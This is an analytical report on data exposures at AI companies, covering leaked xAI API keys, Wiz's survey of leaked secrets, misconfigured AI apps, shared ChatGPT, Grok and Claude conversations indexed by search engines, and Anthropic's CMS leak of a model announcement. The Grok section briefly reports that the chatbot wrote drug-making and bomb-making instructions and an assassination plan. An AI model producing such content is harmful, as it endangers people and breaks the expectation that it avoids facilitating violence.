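xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Its API keys are long strings of characters that a program sends with each request to show which account it is using. Developers often keep such a key in a settings file next to their code. If they publish the whole folder, they publish the key too.

In early 2025, an xAI employee put a file containing one of the company's keys in public code on GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed keys, found the file on 2 March and automatically emailed the developer. About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys wrote on LinkedIn that he had obtained an xAI key from public code. GitGuardian checked and found that it was the same key and that it still worked.

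The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). They included an unreleased version of Grok, a model called "tweet-rejector" and one with "spacex" in its name.

Anyone with the key could query these models as the developer. This was a much smaller loss than leaked model weights would have been, because the models stayed on xAI's computers and the company could cut off access at any time. The main danger was that a model trained on confidential documents might repeat parts of them. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought some of the models had been trained on data from SpaceX or Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. GitGuardian acknowledged that this was speculation and chose not to query the models to find out.

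Caturegli saw no indication that the key gave access to users' data, whereas the later appearance of shared Grok conversations in search engines did expose what users had written. GitGuardian's head of marketing, Carole Winqwist, warned that an attacker could use the access the key did give to tweak a model or try to plant malicious code. That seems exaggerated, since neither GitGuardian nor Krebs reported that the key let anyone change a model.

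The key remained valid for almost two months after GitGuardian's first warning, but that warning went only to the developer. GitGuardian admits that it did not investigate further at the time, although the developer's email address ended in "x.ai". It contacted xAI on 30 April, and xAI removed the code and revoked the key in less than a day. The developer and GitGuardian therefore share some of the blame for the delay. Still, xAI could have searched public code for its own keys, as GitGuardian was doing, and it apparently did not notice this one for two months.

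KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that on 13 July an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting office, published a script containing another xAI key. The key gave access to at least 52 models, including one that xAI had created four days earlier. Caturegli emailed the employee, who soon took the script down, but the key still worked when Krebs published his story the next day.

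In May, Krebs described the person behind the first leak as a member of xAI's technical staff, but in July he wrote that the person worked for DOGE. The May version is better supported because of the email address, though the same person may have worked for both.

### Why revoking a key matters more than finding it

Revoking a key makes the company's servers stop accepting it, so every copy becomes useless at once. Deleting the code that contains the key only stops new people from finding it there. GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project, and other users may have made copies. Automated programs constantly search GitHub for keys, and GitGuardian's is unlikely to be the only one.

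The programming education site freeCodeCamp advises developers to revoke a leaked key before doing anything else, even removing it from the code. Microsoft followed this order in 2023, disabling its token on 24 June and replacing the link on GitHub on 7 July. In the second xAI case, the script disappeared while the key still worked, so anyone who had already copied the key could still use it.

People may hesitate to revoke a leaked key because doing so breaks every program that depends on it, and the developer who leaked it may not know which programs those are. On Azure the problem is worse, because an account owner cannot cancel a single token of the type Microsoft's researchers used. The owner has to replace the account key, which also cancels every other token signed with it. Someone embarrassed about a mistake may also find it easier to delete a file quietly than to ask a colleague to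 disable a key.

Microsoft's scanner had found the storage link, and GitGuardian's had found the first xAI key at the beginning of March. The main problem at both companies was that the alert did not reach anyone who understood it and could cut off access. A company that buys a scanner also needs someone responsible for acting on the results.

| Exposure | Reachable from | Company told | Access closed |
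|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft storage link | 20 July 2020 | 22 June 2023 | 24 June 2023 |
| DeepSeek database | Unknown | January 2025 | By 29 January 2025 |
| First xAI key | By 2 March 2025 | 30 April 2025 | Within a day |
| Second xAI key | 13 July 2025 | Unknown | After KrebsOnSecurity's story of 14 July 2025 |

Microsoft's repair took about 0.2% of the time its link worked, and xAI's took less than 2% of the life of the first exposed key. A company can truthfully report that it acted within hours or days of learning about an exposure, but almost all the risk may have come before it knew.

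### How many AI companies leak keys?

In November 2025, Wiz published its *Exposure Report* on leaked credentials at companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz reported that 65% of the companies had at least one verified leak on GitHub.

The 65% figure is a share of the companies with a presence on GitHub, as SecurityWeek correctly reported. Wiz excluded the few that had none. It cannot be an exact share of all 50 companies, since 65% of 50 is 32.5. The number of companies it represents is probably between 30 and 32.

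SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) identifies the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy. They deliberately searched places that ordinary scanners miss, including old versions of code, deleted copies of projects and the logs of automated jobs. They also searched the personal projects of people who worked for or contributed to each company, whom they found by looking at who followed the company's account, had contributed code or appeared in related networks. In addition, they looked for types of key that AI services had recently introduced and that many scanners did not yet recognise.

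Wiz's thorough method is good for finding leaks. It found a leaked secret even from a company with no public code of its own and only 14 members on GitHub. But the method makes the 65% hard to compare with figures from other surveys, because a shallower search would have found fewer leaks. Wiz also did not search a matching group of companies outside AI. Its researchers assumed from the start that any company with enough code on GitHub has leaked something, so they would presumably have expected a high figure there too.

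The figure counts companies regardless of how serious their leaks were, so a key that lets someone use a paid transcription service at a company's expense counts the same as one that gives access to its research. The worst example in the survey came from a company that Wiz did not have permission to name. A token in a deleted copy of a project gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. Depending on its permissions, such a token could let someone download the models' weights. Other keys from the company's employees exposed the training data for many private models.

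Wiz sells secret scanning, and its survey recommends that companies adopt it immediately. Wiz also chose the survey's method and benefits from a high result, which is a reason to be careful with the headline figure. This conflict of interest is a weaker reason to doubt the individual leaks. Wiz named two of the companies, LangChain and ElevenLabs, and reported that both fixed the problem quickly. Wiz found no leaks at another company with 60 public projects and 28 members, which is evidence that leaks are avoidable.

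Almost half of Wiz's reports to the companies either never reached them or got no answer. Many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. This result may be more useful than the number of leaked keys, because it depends less on how hard Wiz searched. A leaked key is a common mistake that a company can fix in minutes, but only if someone reads the report. The number of leaked keys is not enough to judge a lab's security as a whole.

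### The same mistakes in 2026

Smaller services that resell access to the main models have had some of the largest exposures since then. 404 Media reported that in January 2026 an independent researcher called Harry found that an app called Chat & Ask AI had exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app kept its data on Firebase, a Google service for building apps, with settings that let anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read the stored data.

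Harry reported the fault on 20 January, and the app's maker, Codeway, fixed it across all its apps within hours, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. He then tested 200 iPhone apps for the same mistake and found it in 103. The article does not describe how he chose them, so the proportion among all apps could be different, but Codeway was clearly not unusual.

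The 302.ai exposure in October 2026 resembled Microsoft's more closely. 302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and other models through one service. Cybernews found 17.6 million files, totaling 22.7 terabytes, in publicly accessible storage on Azure, the cloud service Microsoft's researchers had used. The Cybernews team thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain. 302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it.

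Tech Times UK reported that images, video and audio made up about 22 of those terabytes. The chat logs took up very little of the rest, but they were probably the most sensitive part. Some included dates of birth, home addresses and contact details that users had apparently typed in themselves. Another 26,000 or so compressed files held conversation summaries and the documents people had attached to their conversations. The size of an exposure is therefore a poor guide to its harm, including in the case of Microsoft's 38 terabytes.

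Some of the people in the logs had probably never heard of 302.ai. A manufacturer of sex dolls had used the service to run its customer support chatbot, and Cybernews found several of those conversations. The customers had trusted the manufacturer, which passed their messages to 302.ai, which relied on another company's model. The companies that made the models were not involved in the exposure and could not have prevented it by securing their own systems.

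In November 2026, data leaked from apps that people had built with Grok Build, xAI's coding tool. Outside researchers found more than 35,000 of these apps that anyone could open without signing in, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026). Many people who use such tools have never managed a server, so they are less likely than Microsoft's researchers to know that they should check who can open their apps.

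### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds an exposure tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the finding. The delay keeps strangers from learning about the flaw while they can still use it. Publication lets other companies check for the same mistake, gives the researcher credit and, for a security firm such as Wiz, also serves as advertising.

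The Microsoft case went roughly as it should. Access ended two days after Wiz's report, Microsoft completed its investigation on 16 August, and Wiz published on 18 September, 88 days after first contacting Microsoft. Microsoft published its own account the same month and thanked Wiz for the chance to investigate.

In the first xAI case, Caturegli wrote publicly about the key while it was still valid, which might have led attackers to look for it. But a private warning had already failed, and his post prompted GitGuardian to contact the company.

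GitGuardian then spent several hours working out where to send its report. A widely used standard asks companies to list an address for security reports in a file called security.txt on their websites, but xAI had no such file. The one on the site of X, Musk's social network, had expired in January 2024. GitGuardian wrote to a general safety address. Twelve hours later, xAI asked it to submit the report again through a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.

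GitGuardian criticised this because a bounty platform has to sort through reports before passing them on, which can take days. The criticism is fair, but the policy did little harm here because xAI revoked the key a few hours later anyway. xAI didn't tell GitGuardian, which could have wasted time on a second report about a problem that was already fixed.

The process fails when the owner never answers, as happened with many of the reports from Wiz's survey. Researchers who find flaws in software often set a deadline and publish when it passes, so that users can at least protect themselves. This works badly for an open database, because users can do nothing about it and anyone who learns where it is can copy it. It seems better to approach the cloud provider or a national cybersecurity agency than to publish the location.

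Krebs faced a milder version of this problem in July 2025, when he reported on a key that still worked. The script was already gone and he did not print the key, so his story probably added little risk, and it gave xAI a strong reason to act.

### What a researcher may open

Proving that a link or key works requires using it, which can be illegal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Such a law is hard to apply to an open database, because the owner has neither given permission nor blocked access. Using someone else's key is legally riskier, because the owner has restricted access to people with a key.

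In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under this act for security research done in good faith. The policy does not change the act, stop a company from suing or apply in other countries. Written permission from the owner is safer, and many companies give it in advance to researchers who follow the rules of their bug bounty programmes.

When Trend Micro, another security company, investigated SAS tokens with too many permissions, Microsoft advised future researchers that using a token to open other people's data breaks the rules of its Azure programme. It said that researchers who suspect a token is too broad could report it without trying it out.

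Researchers in the other cases differed in how far they looked into what was exposed. Wiz wrote that it ran no intrusive queries on DeepSeek's database beyond listing what was there, though it presumably saw at least a few entries, since it could describe their contents. GitGuardian established which models the xAI key could reach but did not probe them for information. Harry went much further with Chat & Ask AI, extracting and analysing a million messages from a sample of 60,000 users.

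Harry's approach is hard to justify as a way to prove the flaw. He could have created two accounts of his own and shown that one could read the other's messages. Instead, he copied a million real messages, which created another collection of private conversations that somebody could lose or steal. The sample let him describe what kinds of things were exposed, which may have made the public take the case more seriously, but a much smaller sample would have been enough for that.

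Microsoft's rule goes to the other extreme and can keep the public from learning what was exposed. If Wiz had reported the storage link in 2023 without opening it, only Microsoft would have known what was in the account. The public would have read that the exposure concerned two former employees and no customers, but would not have learned that it included passwords and messages from 359 people, or that outsiders could have tampered with the models. A reasonable compromise would let researchers list file names and sizes and open a few files, but copy only what they need for the report.

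## ChatGPT, Grok and Claude: shared conversations in search engines

Between July 2025 and July 2026, people found other users' conversations with ChatGPT, Grok and Claude through ordinary web searches. Those users had pressed a "share" button, typically to send a conversation to one other person, and search engines listed the pages that the button created. Nobody had left a database open, and no employee had published a key, as one did at xAI. The companies and their critics still disagree about who made the mistake.

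### How a shared conversation becomes a search result

When someone shares a Claude conversation, Anthropic copies it to a web page with its own address. Anyone with the address can read the page without a Claude account, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. Messages sent afterwards stay private, as do attached files. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, reports that most competitors' share buttons work the same way.

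The address of a shared conversation contains a long random string, so a stranger cannot guess it. It works like a password, but people forward web addresses and sometimes post them on forums.

Search engines discover pages with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page. If somebody posts a shared link where a crawler can read it, the search engine can add the address to its index. Strangers can then find the conversation without being sent the link. For example, searching Google for "site:claude.ai/share" returned pages from the part of Anthropic's website that holds shared conversations.

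A website's owner has three main ways to prevent this. The owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to open certain pages. A noindex instruction, placed in a page's code or in the header the server sends with it, asks search engines not to list the page. Both are only requests, which the major search engines honour and others may ignore. Requiring a login protects the page because the server refuses to send it to anyone without permission.

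A noindex instruction is better at keeping a page out of search results than blocking crawlers with robots.txt, because a search engine can learn that a page exists without opening it. If a forum post links to a shared conversation, Google's crawler reads the address in the post and Google may list it, perhaps with the words of the link. Google's guide for site owners, as quoted in the forum thread *Google changed how they process robots.txt in Discourse?*, warns of this and recommends a password or a noindex instruction instead. Listing the address alone does little harm to most websites, but anyone who has the address of a shared conversation can read it.

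A noindex instruction does not work on a page that robots.txt blocks, because the crawler has to open the page to read the instruction. An owner who wants to keep a page out of Google's results therefore has to let Google's crawler open it.

### ChatGPT, summer 2025

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users the clearest choice. Besides creating a link, they could choose to make the conversation "discoverable", and OpenAI warned them that this would make it visible in Google, according to *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* (Martin, 2025).

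On 30 July 2025, Fast Company reported that thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations were appearing in Google. It found nearly 4,500 by searching only ChatGPT's shared pages, though Dataconomy's *ChatGPT conversations are showing up in Google search* (2025) cautions that this may not have been the total. Within a week, *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* (Cox, 2025) reported that a researcher had collected about 22 times as many. The larger number is a more reliable minimum because the researcher had copies of the conversations, while the smaller one depended on which results Google displayed.

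Many conversations in the researcher's collection were harmless, such as requests to write LinkedIn posts. Others contained what looked like non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and people's relationship problems.

OpenAI apologised, removed the option and said it was working to get the conversations out of search engines. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". Stuckey announced only the removal of the option, though Martin describes this as the end of the share button.

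OpenAI could have foreseen the problem. In 2023, Google had to stop its search engine from listing shared conversations with Bard, its chatbot at the time, according to Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (2026).

### Grok, August 2025

The Grok exposure was larger, and xAI gave users less warning. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed hundreds of thousands of shared Grok conversations, and the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* gave a similar figure. xAI had not told users that search engines might list what they shared, and it did not answer Forbes's request for comment.

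The BBC saw conversations in which users asked for a secure password, weight-loss meal plans and answers about medical conditions. In one conversation, Grok gave detailed instructions for making a Class A drug, the most serious category in British law. Forbes found bomb-making instructions and a plan Grok had written for assassinating Elon Musk. The conversations embarrassed xAI as well as its users because they showed what Grok would write.

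### Claude, September 2025 and July 2026

Claude conversations appeared in search results twice. In September 2025, Google estimated that it had indexed just under 600 of them. Some revealed the names and email addresses of companies' staff. Unlike xAI, Anthropic had kept uploaded files private, but some of Claude's answers quoted from those files, which made parts of them public.

Anthropic told Forbes that the conversations were visible only because users had posted the links online, and that it blocked crawlers. Forbes then spoke to a user identifiable from a work conversation, who denied posting it. Both accounts could be true if the person who received the link posted it, but in that case the user had no control over whether the conversation became public.

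In late July 2026, members of a Reddit forum about Claude found that the "site:" search for shared conversations worked again. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* gives at least 200 conversations across more than two dozen pages of results, while WIRED got "about 612 results" from Microsoft's Bing after Google had stopped showing them. Staunstrup wrote of thousands, but the counts with a known method are in the hundreds. As with ChatGPT, these counts are probably too low.

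These numbers understate how serious the material was. *A Whole Bunch of People's Claude Chats Are Publicly Accessible Online* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes what appeared to be a real patient's medical report, clinical trial results with patients' names, employee reviews, and documents listing the names and phone numbers of primary school children. Some of this material came from artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude and can publish separately.

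Anthropic replied that it does not give search engines lists of shared conversations, and that nobody can guess or find the links "unless people choose to share them themselves". It told Harrison Dupré that the system was working as intended. Google told Horne (2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*) that site owners decide whether search engines may list their pages, and that many search engines had listed the shared conversations.

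Google had the stronger case in this exchange. On 27 July Search Engine Journal tested Claude's shared pages and found that Anthropic was using the two conflicting measures, a noindex header and a robots.txt block that stopped Google from reading it. The publication could not establish when Anthropic had added the header. WIRED had found no noindex tag on a sample of the exposed pages, so either Anthropic added the header later or WIRED checked only the pages' code. Either way, Google could not have read the instruction while the block was in place.

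The arrangement is hard to excuse because Anthropic was relying on the same block in September 2025, when the block first failed. Anthropic then had more than ten months to fix the problem, which Google's public guide explains. It now tells users that every shared conversation carries a noindex instruction. That instruction works with Google only if Anthropic has also lifted the block, and Anthropic does not say whether it has.

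### Grok Build, November 2026

xAI's coding tool Grok Build can write an app and publish it from the same chat. The security firm Claroc tried 43,551 addresses of apps published with the tool and found 37,571 still online. Of these, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login, according to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026). Claroc published its report on 10 November 2026, after xAI had changed its name to SpaceXSI.

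Most of the open apps were games, calculators and advertising pages, which their makers probably wanted people to see. Claroc estimated that about one in ten contained internal or sensitive information and that 650 to 800 held private data. Examples included a roster of more than 3,500 hospital employees, an intensive care patient's clinical briefing and a timesheet app with 18 readable passwords in its code. SpaceXSI and X employees had made 24 of the open apps. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Grok Build* that one of them contained an advertising proposal, marked confidential, from X to a US federal agency.

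Someone publishing an app chose between "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". In the paid account that Claroc tested, "Anyone with the link" was selected by default. SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators choose to publish them, and that its employees' accounts default to "Only you". Claroc agreed that publishing is deliberate. But someone publishing an app for three colleagues can overlook a setting that opens it to everyone.

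SpaceXSI's reply weakens its case because, if the company thinks "Only you" is the right default for its employees, it is hard to see why customers should start with the most open setting. SpaceXSI also doesn't explain the 24 staff apps. The employees may have changed the setting, used other accounts or published the apps before the safer default existed.

The 94.7% is not good evidence of how many people overlooked the setting, partly because of the games and partly because Claroc's way of finding apps probably favoured open ones. Claroc found the apps in records of lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Each app had its own name ending in "grok.me", which a browser has to look up in DNS before it can open the app. An app that only its creator uses generates fewer lookups, so Claroc was less likely to find it.

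This method also shows that a link can become public even if nobody posts it. The random part of a Claude link comes after the site's name and never enters the DNS. In a Grok Build link, it was part of the name, so opening the app could leave a record of its full address. Muse, another AI product, had the same weakness in October 2026, and its team turned off sharing immediately.

SpaceXSI took down its employees' 24 apps after Claroc reported them on 8 and 9 November. By 12 November there was no public sign that SpaceXSI had changed the default or secured the other apps. Claroc published two days after first contacting the company, which gave it very little time to protect thousands of customers.

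Grok Build had already caused a different problem in July, when it sent far more of customers' code to SpaceXAI's storage than it needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The apps in November, by contrast, were open to the public.

### Is it a leak if the user pressed the button?

The companies' defence is that users consented. Conversations with all three chatbots were private until a user took a deliberate step, and Anthropic labelled the resulting link "public". Ancell (2026) reports in *Claude chats and workspaces turn up on Google, revealing avoidable privacy flaw* that developers wanted Anthropic to block search indexing by default, while other people thought users had knowingly made their links public. In *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google*, the security expert Bruce Schneier summed up Anthropic's position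 more critically as "it's not their problem".

Critics answer that people expect a link to reach only those they send it to. *Think before you link*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, records the objection that "Anyone with a link" did not make clear that a conversation could appear in search results. The phrase describes who can open a page but not how strangers might get the link. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) describes the mistake as treating "a public link as a private handoff".

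What users saw on the screen differed a good deal:

| Product | What the user saw | Mention of search engines |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | A separate option to make the conversation "discoverable" | Yes |
| Grok, 2025 | A share button | No |
| Claude conversations, 2026 | A "public" link that "anyone with the link can view" | No |
| Claude artifacts, 2026 | A notice that publishing opens the work to the whole internet | Yes |
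| Grok Build, 2026 | "Anyone with the link", already selected | Not in the option's name |

The argument that users consented is strong for ChatGPT, where they had to choose search visibility separately, but it fails for Grok. Claude's conversations fall in between, because "public" is a fair warning but "anyone with the link" weakens that warning. Anthropic's notice for artifacts was clearer, telling users that their work would be "accessible to anyone on the internet and potentially visible in search engine results". Anthropic could have used the same wording on the screen for sharing conversations.

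A clear warning does not prevent every mistake. Some ChatGPT users saw one and still published conversations about confidential contracts. In June 2025, people using Meta's AI app posted conversations to a public feed, seemingly by accident, despite a disclaimer. Nobody knows how many ChatGPT users misunderstood the option, since some were surely happy for their conversations to be found. But OpenAI, which had a stronger case than xAI or Anthropic that its users had consented, still decided that the feature caused too many accidents.

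Consent also covers only the person who gives it. The patients and schoolchildren whose details appeared in the Claude pages had not pressed anything.

The Grok and Claude conversations seem to be accidental exposures, for which the companies share responsibility with users. The companies could have kept these pages out of the major search engines while barely inconveniencing people who only wanted to send a link. The ChatGPT case looks more like many individual mistakes that a badly judged feature made easy. It is less clear whether any of this was a personal data breach under EU law, which requires a failure of security, because the pages were open by design. For the same reason, Dent (2026), in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*, goes a little far in blaming a "flaw" in Grok Build, at least for the sharing setting.

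Anthropic already uses a safer design on its Team and Enterprise plans, where members cannot create public links. They can share conversations only with people who sign in, either colleagues or, if an administrator allows it, outsiders invited by email. Users on individual plans cannot limit a public link to particular people. Requiring named recipients to log in would make sharing slower, but it would protect a conversation even if somebody posted the link.

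However, a login also has to check whether the user is authorized. Claroc used Grok Build to make a test app for a sales team of four, with invented customer records. The app asked visitors to sign in with Google but never checked whether they belonged to the team, so an uninvited account could read, change and delete the records.

### Why removal is only partial

Removing a shared conversation from Google's results leaves the page online. When Nolan wrote about the Claude case, the search no longer worked, but many of the links still did. Anyone who had saved a working link could keep reading the conversation until its owner turned off sharing.

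Turning off sharing disables the link at once, but the address can stay in search results until the search engine checks the page again. Anthropic points users to a Google tool that speeds up its removal. Turning off sharing for a conversation does not withdraw the artifacts made in it, and the user has to withdraw those separately. On the Monday after the Reddit discovery, Axios could no longer find Claude conversations through Google but could still find artifacts, including business plans and planning documents for a clinical trial.

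Removing a page from Google does not remove it from other search engines. The Claude links also appeared in Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo, and Bing still listed hundreds of them after Google had stopped.

Users and companies can do little about copies of shared conversations. Archiving services save public pages automatically, and a noindex instruction has no effect on copies held by other sites. TechSpot reported that many of the Claude conversations were already circulating by the time the search results disappeared. A researcher's collection of nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations also remained intact after OpenAI removed its option. People who had written about their health or marriage had no way to stop others from connecting the text with them.

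## Anthropic, March 2026: unpublished documents on an open content system

Four months before Claude conversations reappeared in Google, Anthropic exposed unpublished material of its own. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that the public could access close to 3,000 unpublished files from the content management system (CMS) behind the company's website. They included the draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet made public.

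### Open files and open page content

The CMS comes from an outside supplier, Sanity, according to iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an account by a developer who wanted to check whether the leak was real. Sanity stores the text and images for the site. When somebody opens a page on anthropic.com, Anthropic's server fetches them from Sanity, puts them into a template and sends the visitor the finished page.

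Visitors therefore don't need to contact Sanity. But by default, Sanity's API gives published content to anyone who requests it, without a login. This suits customers whose pages load content directly into the visitor's browser. Anthropic had left anonymous access on, but its pages don't load content this way, so it could probably have switched that access off without affecting its website.

A stranger could get two kinds of material. One was uploaded files, such as images, PDFs and audio, which each receive their own web address. Nolan described these files as public by default, but Sanity's *Keeping your data safe* says that files stored with a website's content are always public at their addresses, and customers cannot change this. Only files in a separate part of the product, the Media Library, can have their own access settings. Anthropic's staff may therefore have had no private setting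 available for some of the files.

A file's address contains a code that is calculated from the file's contents and that nobody could realistically guess. But if the owner leaves the content collection public, a stranger can ask the API for a list of addresses, and the code no longer protects the file.

The other kind of material was the text of web pages, which Sanity stores as structured records. The Mythos announcement seems to have leaked as one of these records, because a copy that circulated online included the API query used to fetch it.

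Anthropic called the announcement a draft, but somebody there had apparently published it within Sanity, the CMS. Sanity hides drafts from anonymous requests and gives them identifiers that contain a dot, whereas the circulating copy had the identifier "featureMythos". The developer also guessed that Anthropic had published the text in Sanity but had not yet set up its own server to build a page from it. An employee who checked the website would have seen nothing new and could easily have assumed that the text was still private.

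If this is right, the exposure took two mistakes, and Anthropic could have prevented it either by closing anonymous access or by leaving the announcement as a draft in Sanity.

### AI tools and the search for open files

The developer noticed that image addresses on Anthropic's website contained the company's Sanity project ID. They then asked Claude to try querying Sanity's API with it, and Claude retrieved the content behind the website.

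An experienced programmer could have done the same by reading Sanity's manual and learning its query language. Claude saved the developer that work, but the developer had already recognised the system and guessed where the weakness was. They also knew there was something to find, because they had seen the leaked copy.

Nolan notes that AI coding tools can also scan an entire collection and match up files that belong together. Such a tool would have helped here, since anyone searching Anthropic's files by hand would have had to sort through thousands of logos and banners. A company can no longer expect a sensitive document to go unnoticed among worthless ones.

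Fortune did not describe the tools used by the people who first found the files, so it is unclear how much AI helped them. Anthropic, which has boasted of automating much of its software development with Claude, said that its own AI tools had nothing to do with the mistake.

### A repair that left old versions readable

Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on Thursday 26 March. Anthropic acted the same day, and Fortune reported that the public could no longer search the store or retrieve documents from it.

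That was only partly true. The developer requested the Mythos announcement from the API and got an error, presumably because Anthropic had deleted it. When they requested the announcement as it stood at an earlier time, they received the full text.

Sanity records every change so that customers can recover earlier versions. Sanity's *History experience* says these records are kept for 3 days on the free plan and 365 days on the enterprise plan. They include deleted documents, and Sanity's *Data retention policy* says customers must send a separate "purge" command to remove one permanently. Sanity's *History*, last updated in January 2026, warned that anyone who could read a document could also read all its previous revisions.

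The developer concluded that, beyond the Mythos text, anyone could read every stored revision of every post in Anthropic's CMS, including any wording the company had changed or cut.

The developer emailed Anthropic at 10 p.m. on 26 March and got a reply nine minutes later. By the next morning, Anthropic had closed all anonymous access through the API. The developer does not give a time zone, but Fortune's story went online at 10:25 p.m. New York time, so the old versions were probably still readable when it appeared.

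Anthropic responded much more quickly than xAI did in 2025, when GitGuardian spent hours looking for somewhere to send its report. But an outsider should not have had to check whether the fix worked. Anthropic seems to have removed the document that Fortune pointed out but left open the anonymous access that had exposed it. It should have closed that access before deleting anything, which would also have protected documents that nobody had noticed yet.

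Someone checking a repair like this should log out, repeat the request that exposed the material, and then try every other way the system can supply it. In Sanity, these are old revisions, the files' own addresses and a live feed of changes to the CMS. Repeating only the original request would have missed the problem here, because that request no longer worked.

The second repair, closing the API, stopped strangers from looking up the addresses of files, but under Sanity's rules anyone who had already saved an address could still open the file. Deleting the file would prevent that, though a copy might stay in Sanity's delivery network until it expired. Anthropic did not say which files it had deleted.

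The Mythos announcement had been in the CMS for less than two weeks; Anthropic created it on 13 March and last edited it the same day. Nobody has reported when the other files became publicly accessible, but some belonged to older blog posts, so they may have been open for much longer. Anthropic did not say how many outsiders had downloaded any of the files.

### What the files contained

Most of the files were harmless. Nolan describes many as discarded or unused images, banners and logos from past blog posts.

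One image's title described an employee's "parental leave". Nolan did not report whether the title identified the employee. If it did, an assessor using ENISA's formula might assign 1 for simple data, multiply by 1 because the person was identifiable, and add 0.5 because the number of recipients was unknown. The total would be 1.5, which is low. The image is more interesting because it suggests that staff had put internal material into a system meant for publishing.

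A PDF described a private two-day retreat in the English countryside for the heads of large European companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, planned to attend, and guests would hear from lawmakers and try unreleased Claude features. The PDF did not name the other guests. Knowing in advance where prominent people will gather can help a protester or a stalker, so this document posed a small physical risk that the rest of the material did not. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), Nolan described the venue as an 18th-century manor without naming it.

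The Mythos announcement was the most valuable item to competitors. Anthropic wrote that it had finished training the model, which it called "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". Mythos would belong to a new class, larger and more expensive than Opus, which had been the company's top range. It scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

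Anthropic also warned that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected a wave of models able to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, and planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their code first.

This warning made the leak sound alarming, but none of the passages journalists quoted would help anyone carry out an attack. A list of the flaws Mythos had found would have been far more dangerous, but there is no indication that the files included one.

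### How Fortune checked the leak

A convincing announcement of a new AI model is easy to fake, so Fortune needed evidence beyond the text that this one was real. The document was structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date, which suggested a planned launch. Two security specialists, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, examined the material. Pauwels assessed the collection at Fortune's request and provided the figure of close to 3,000 files.

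Accounts differ on who found the exposed data. Fortune wrote that Paz and Pauwels had "separately located and reviewed" the documents. Quartz, another business news outlet, credited Nolan with finding the data and said that both men had assessed it at Fortune's request. Fortune's version is more likely to be right because it is first-hand, though its wording does not rule out that Nolan found the data too. If two researchers found the files independently, other people probably could have as well.

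When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers, that the retreat was real and that a mistake in the CMS had made the drafts accessible. This is strong evidence, because the company had good reason to deny or play down all of it.

Later evidence supports Fortune's account of the text. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) found that copies circulating online matched Fortune's description. This is weak confirmation because a forger could have worked from Fortune's article. The developer behind iter.ca had better evidence because they retrieved the announcement from Anthropic's own system.

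Fortune told Anthropic before publishing, which gave the company a chance to protect the files, as in coordinated disclosure. But Fortune published the same day, relying on an incomplete repair. A security researcher would normally allow more time and test the repair. News organisations are under more pressure to publish quickly, especially when other people have the same documents. Fortune could have reduced the risk by asking one of its experts to try to get the files by another route.

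### "A significant security lapse"

Fortune published two stories two minutes apart, one about the exposure and one about the model. It called the incident "a significant security lapse" in the headline of the exposure story, but wrote more cautiously in the opening sentence that it "appears to be" one. Neither phrase came from a named expert, so the judgment was Fortune's own.

Anthropic replied that the material consisted of "early drafts of content considered for publication". It said the exposure "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture" and blamed "human error in the CMS configuration".

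The second part of this reply is important, and nobody has contradicted it. Readers who saw only the headline might have worried that their conversations with Claude had been exposed. Fortune reported no customer records, passwords or model weights among the files. The security of Anthropic's website also shows little about how the company protects its models.

The description of the files as early drafts is less complete, but it fits the Mythos announcement fairly well. The Decoder reports two versions, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Both gave the same explanation of why the name was suitable, and the Capybara version still had Mythos in its subtitle. Anthropic was evidently still choosing a name and had not proofread the draft.

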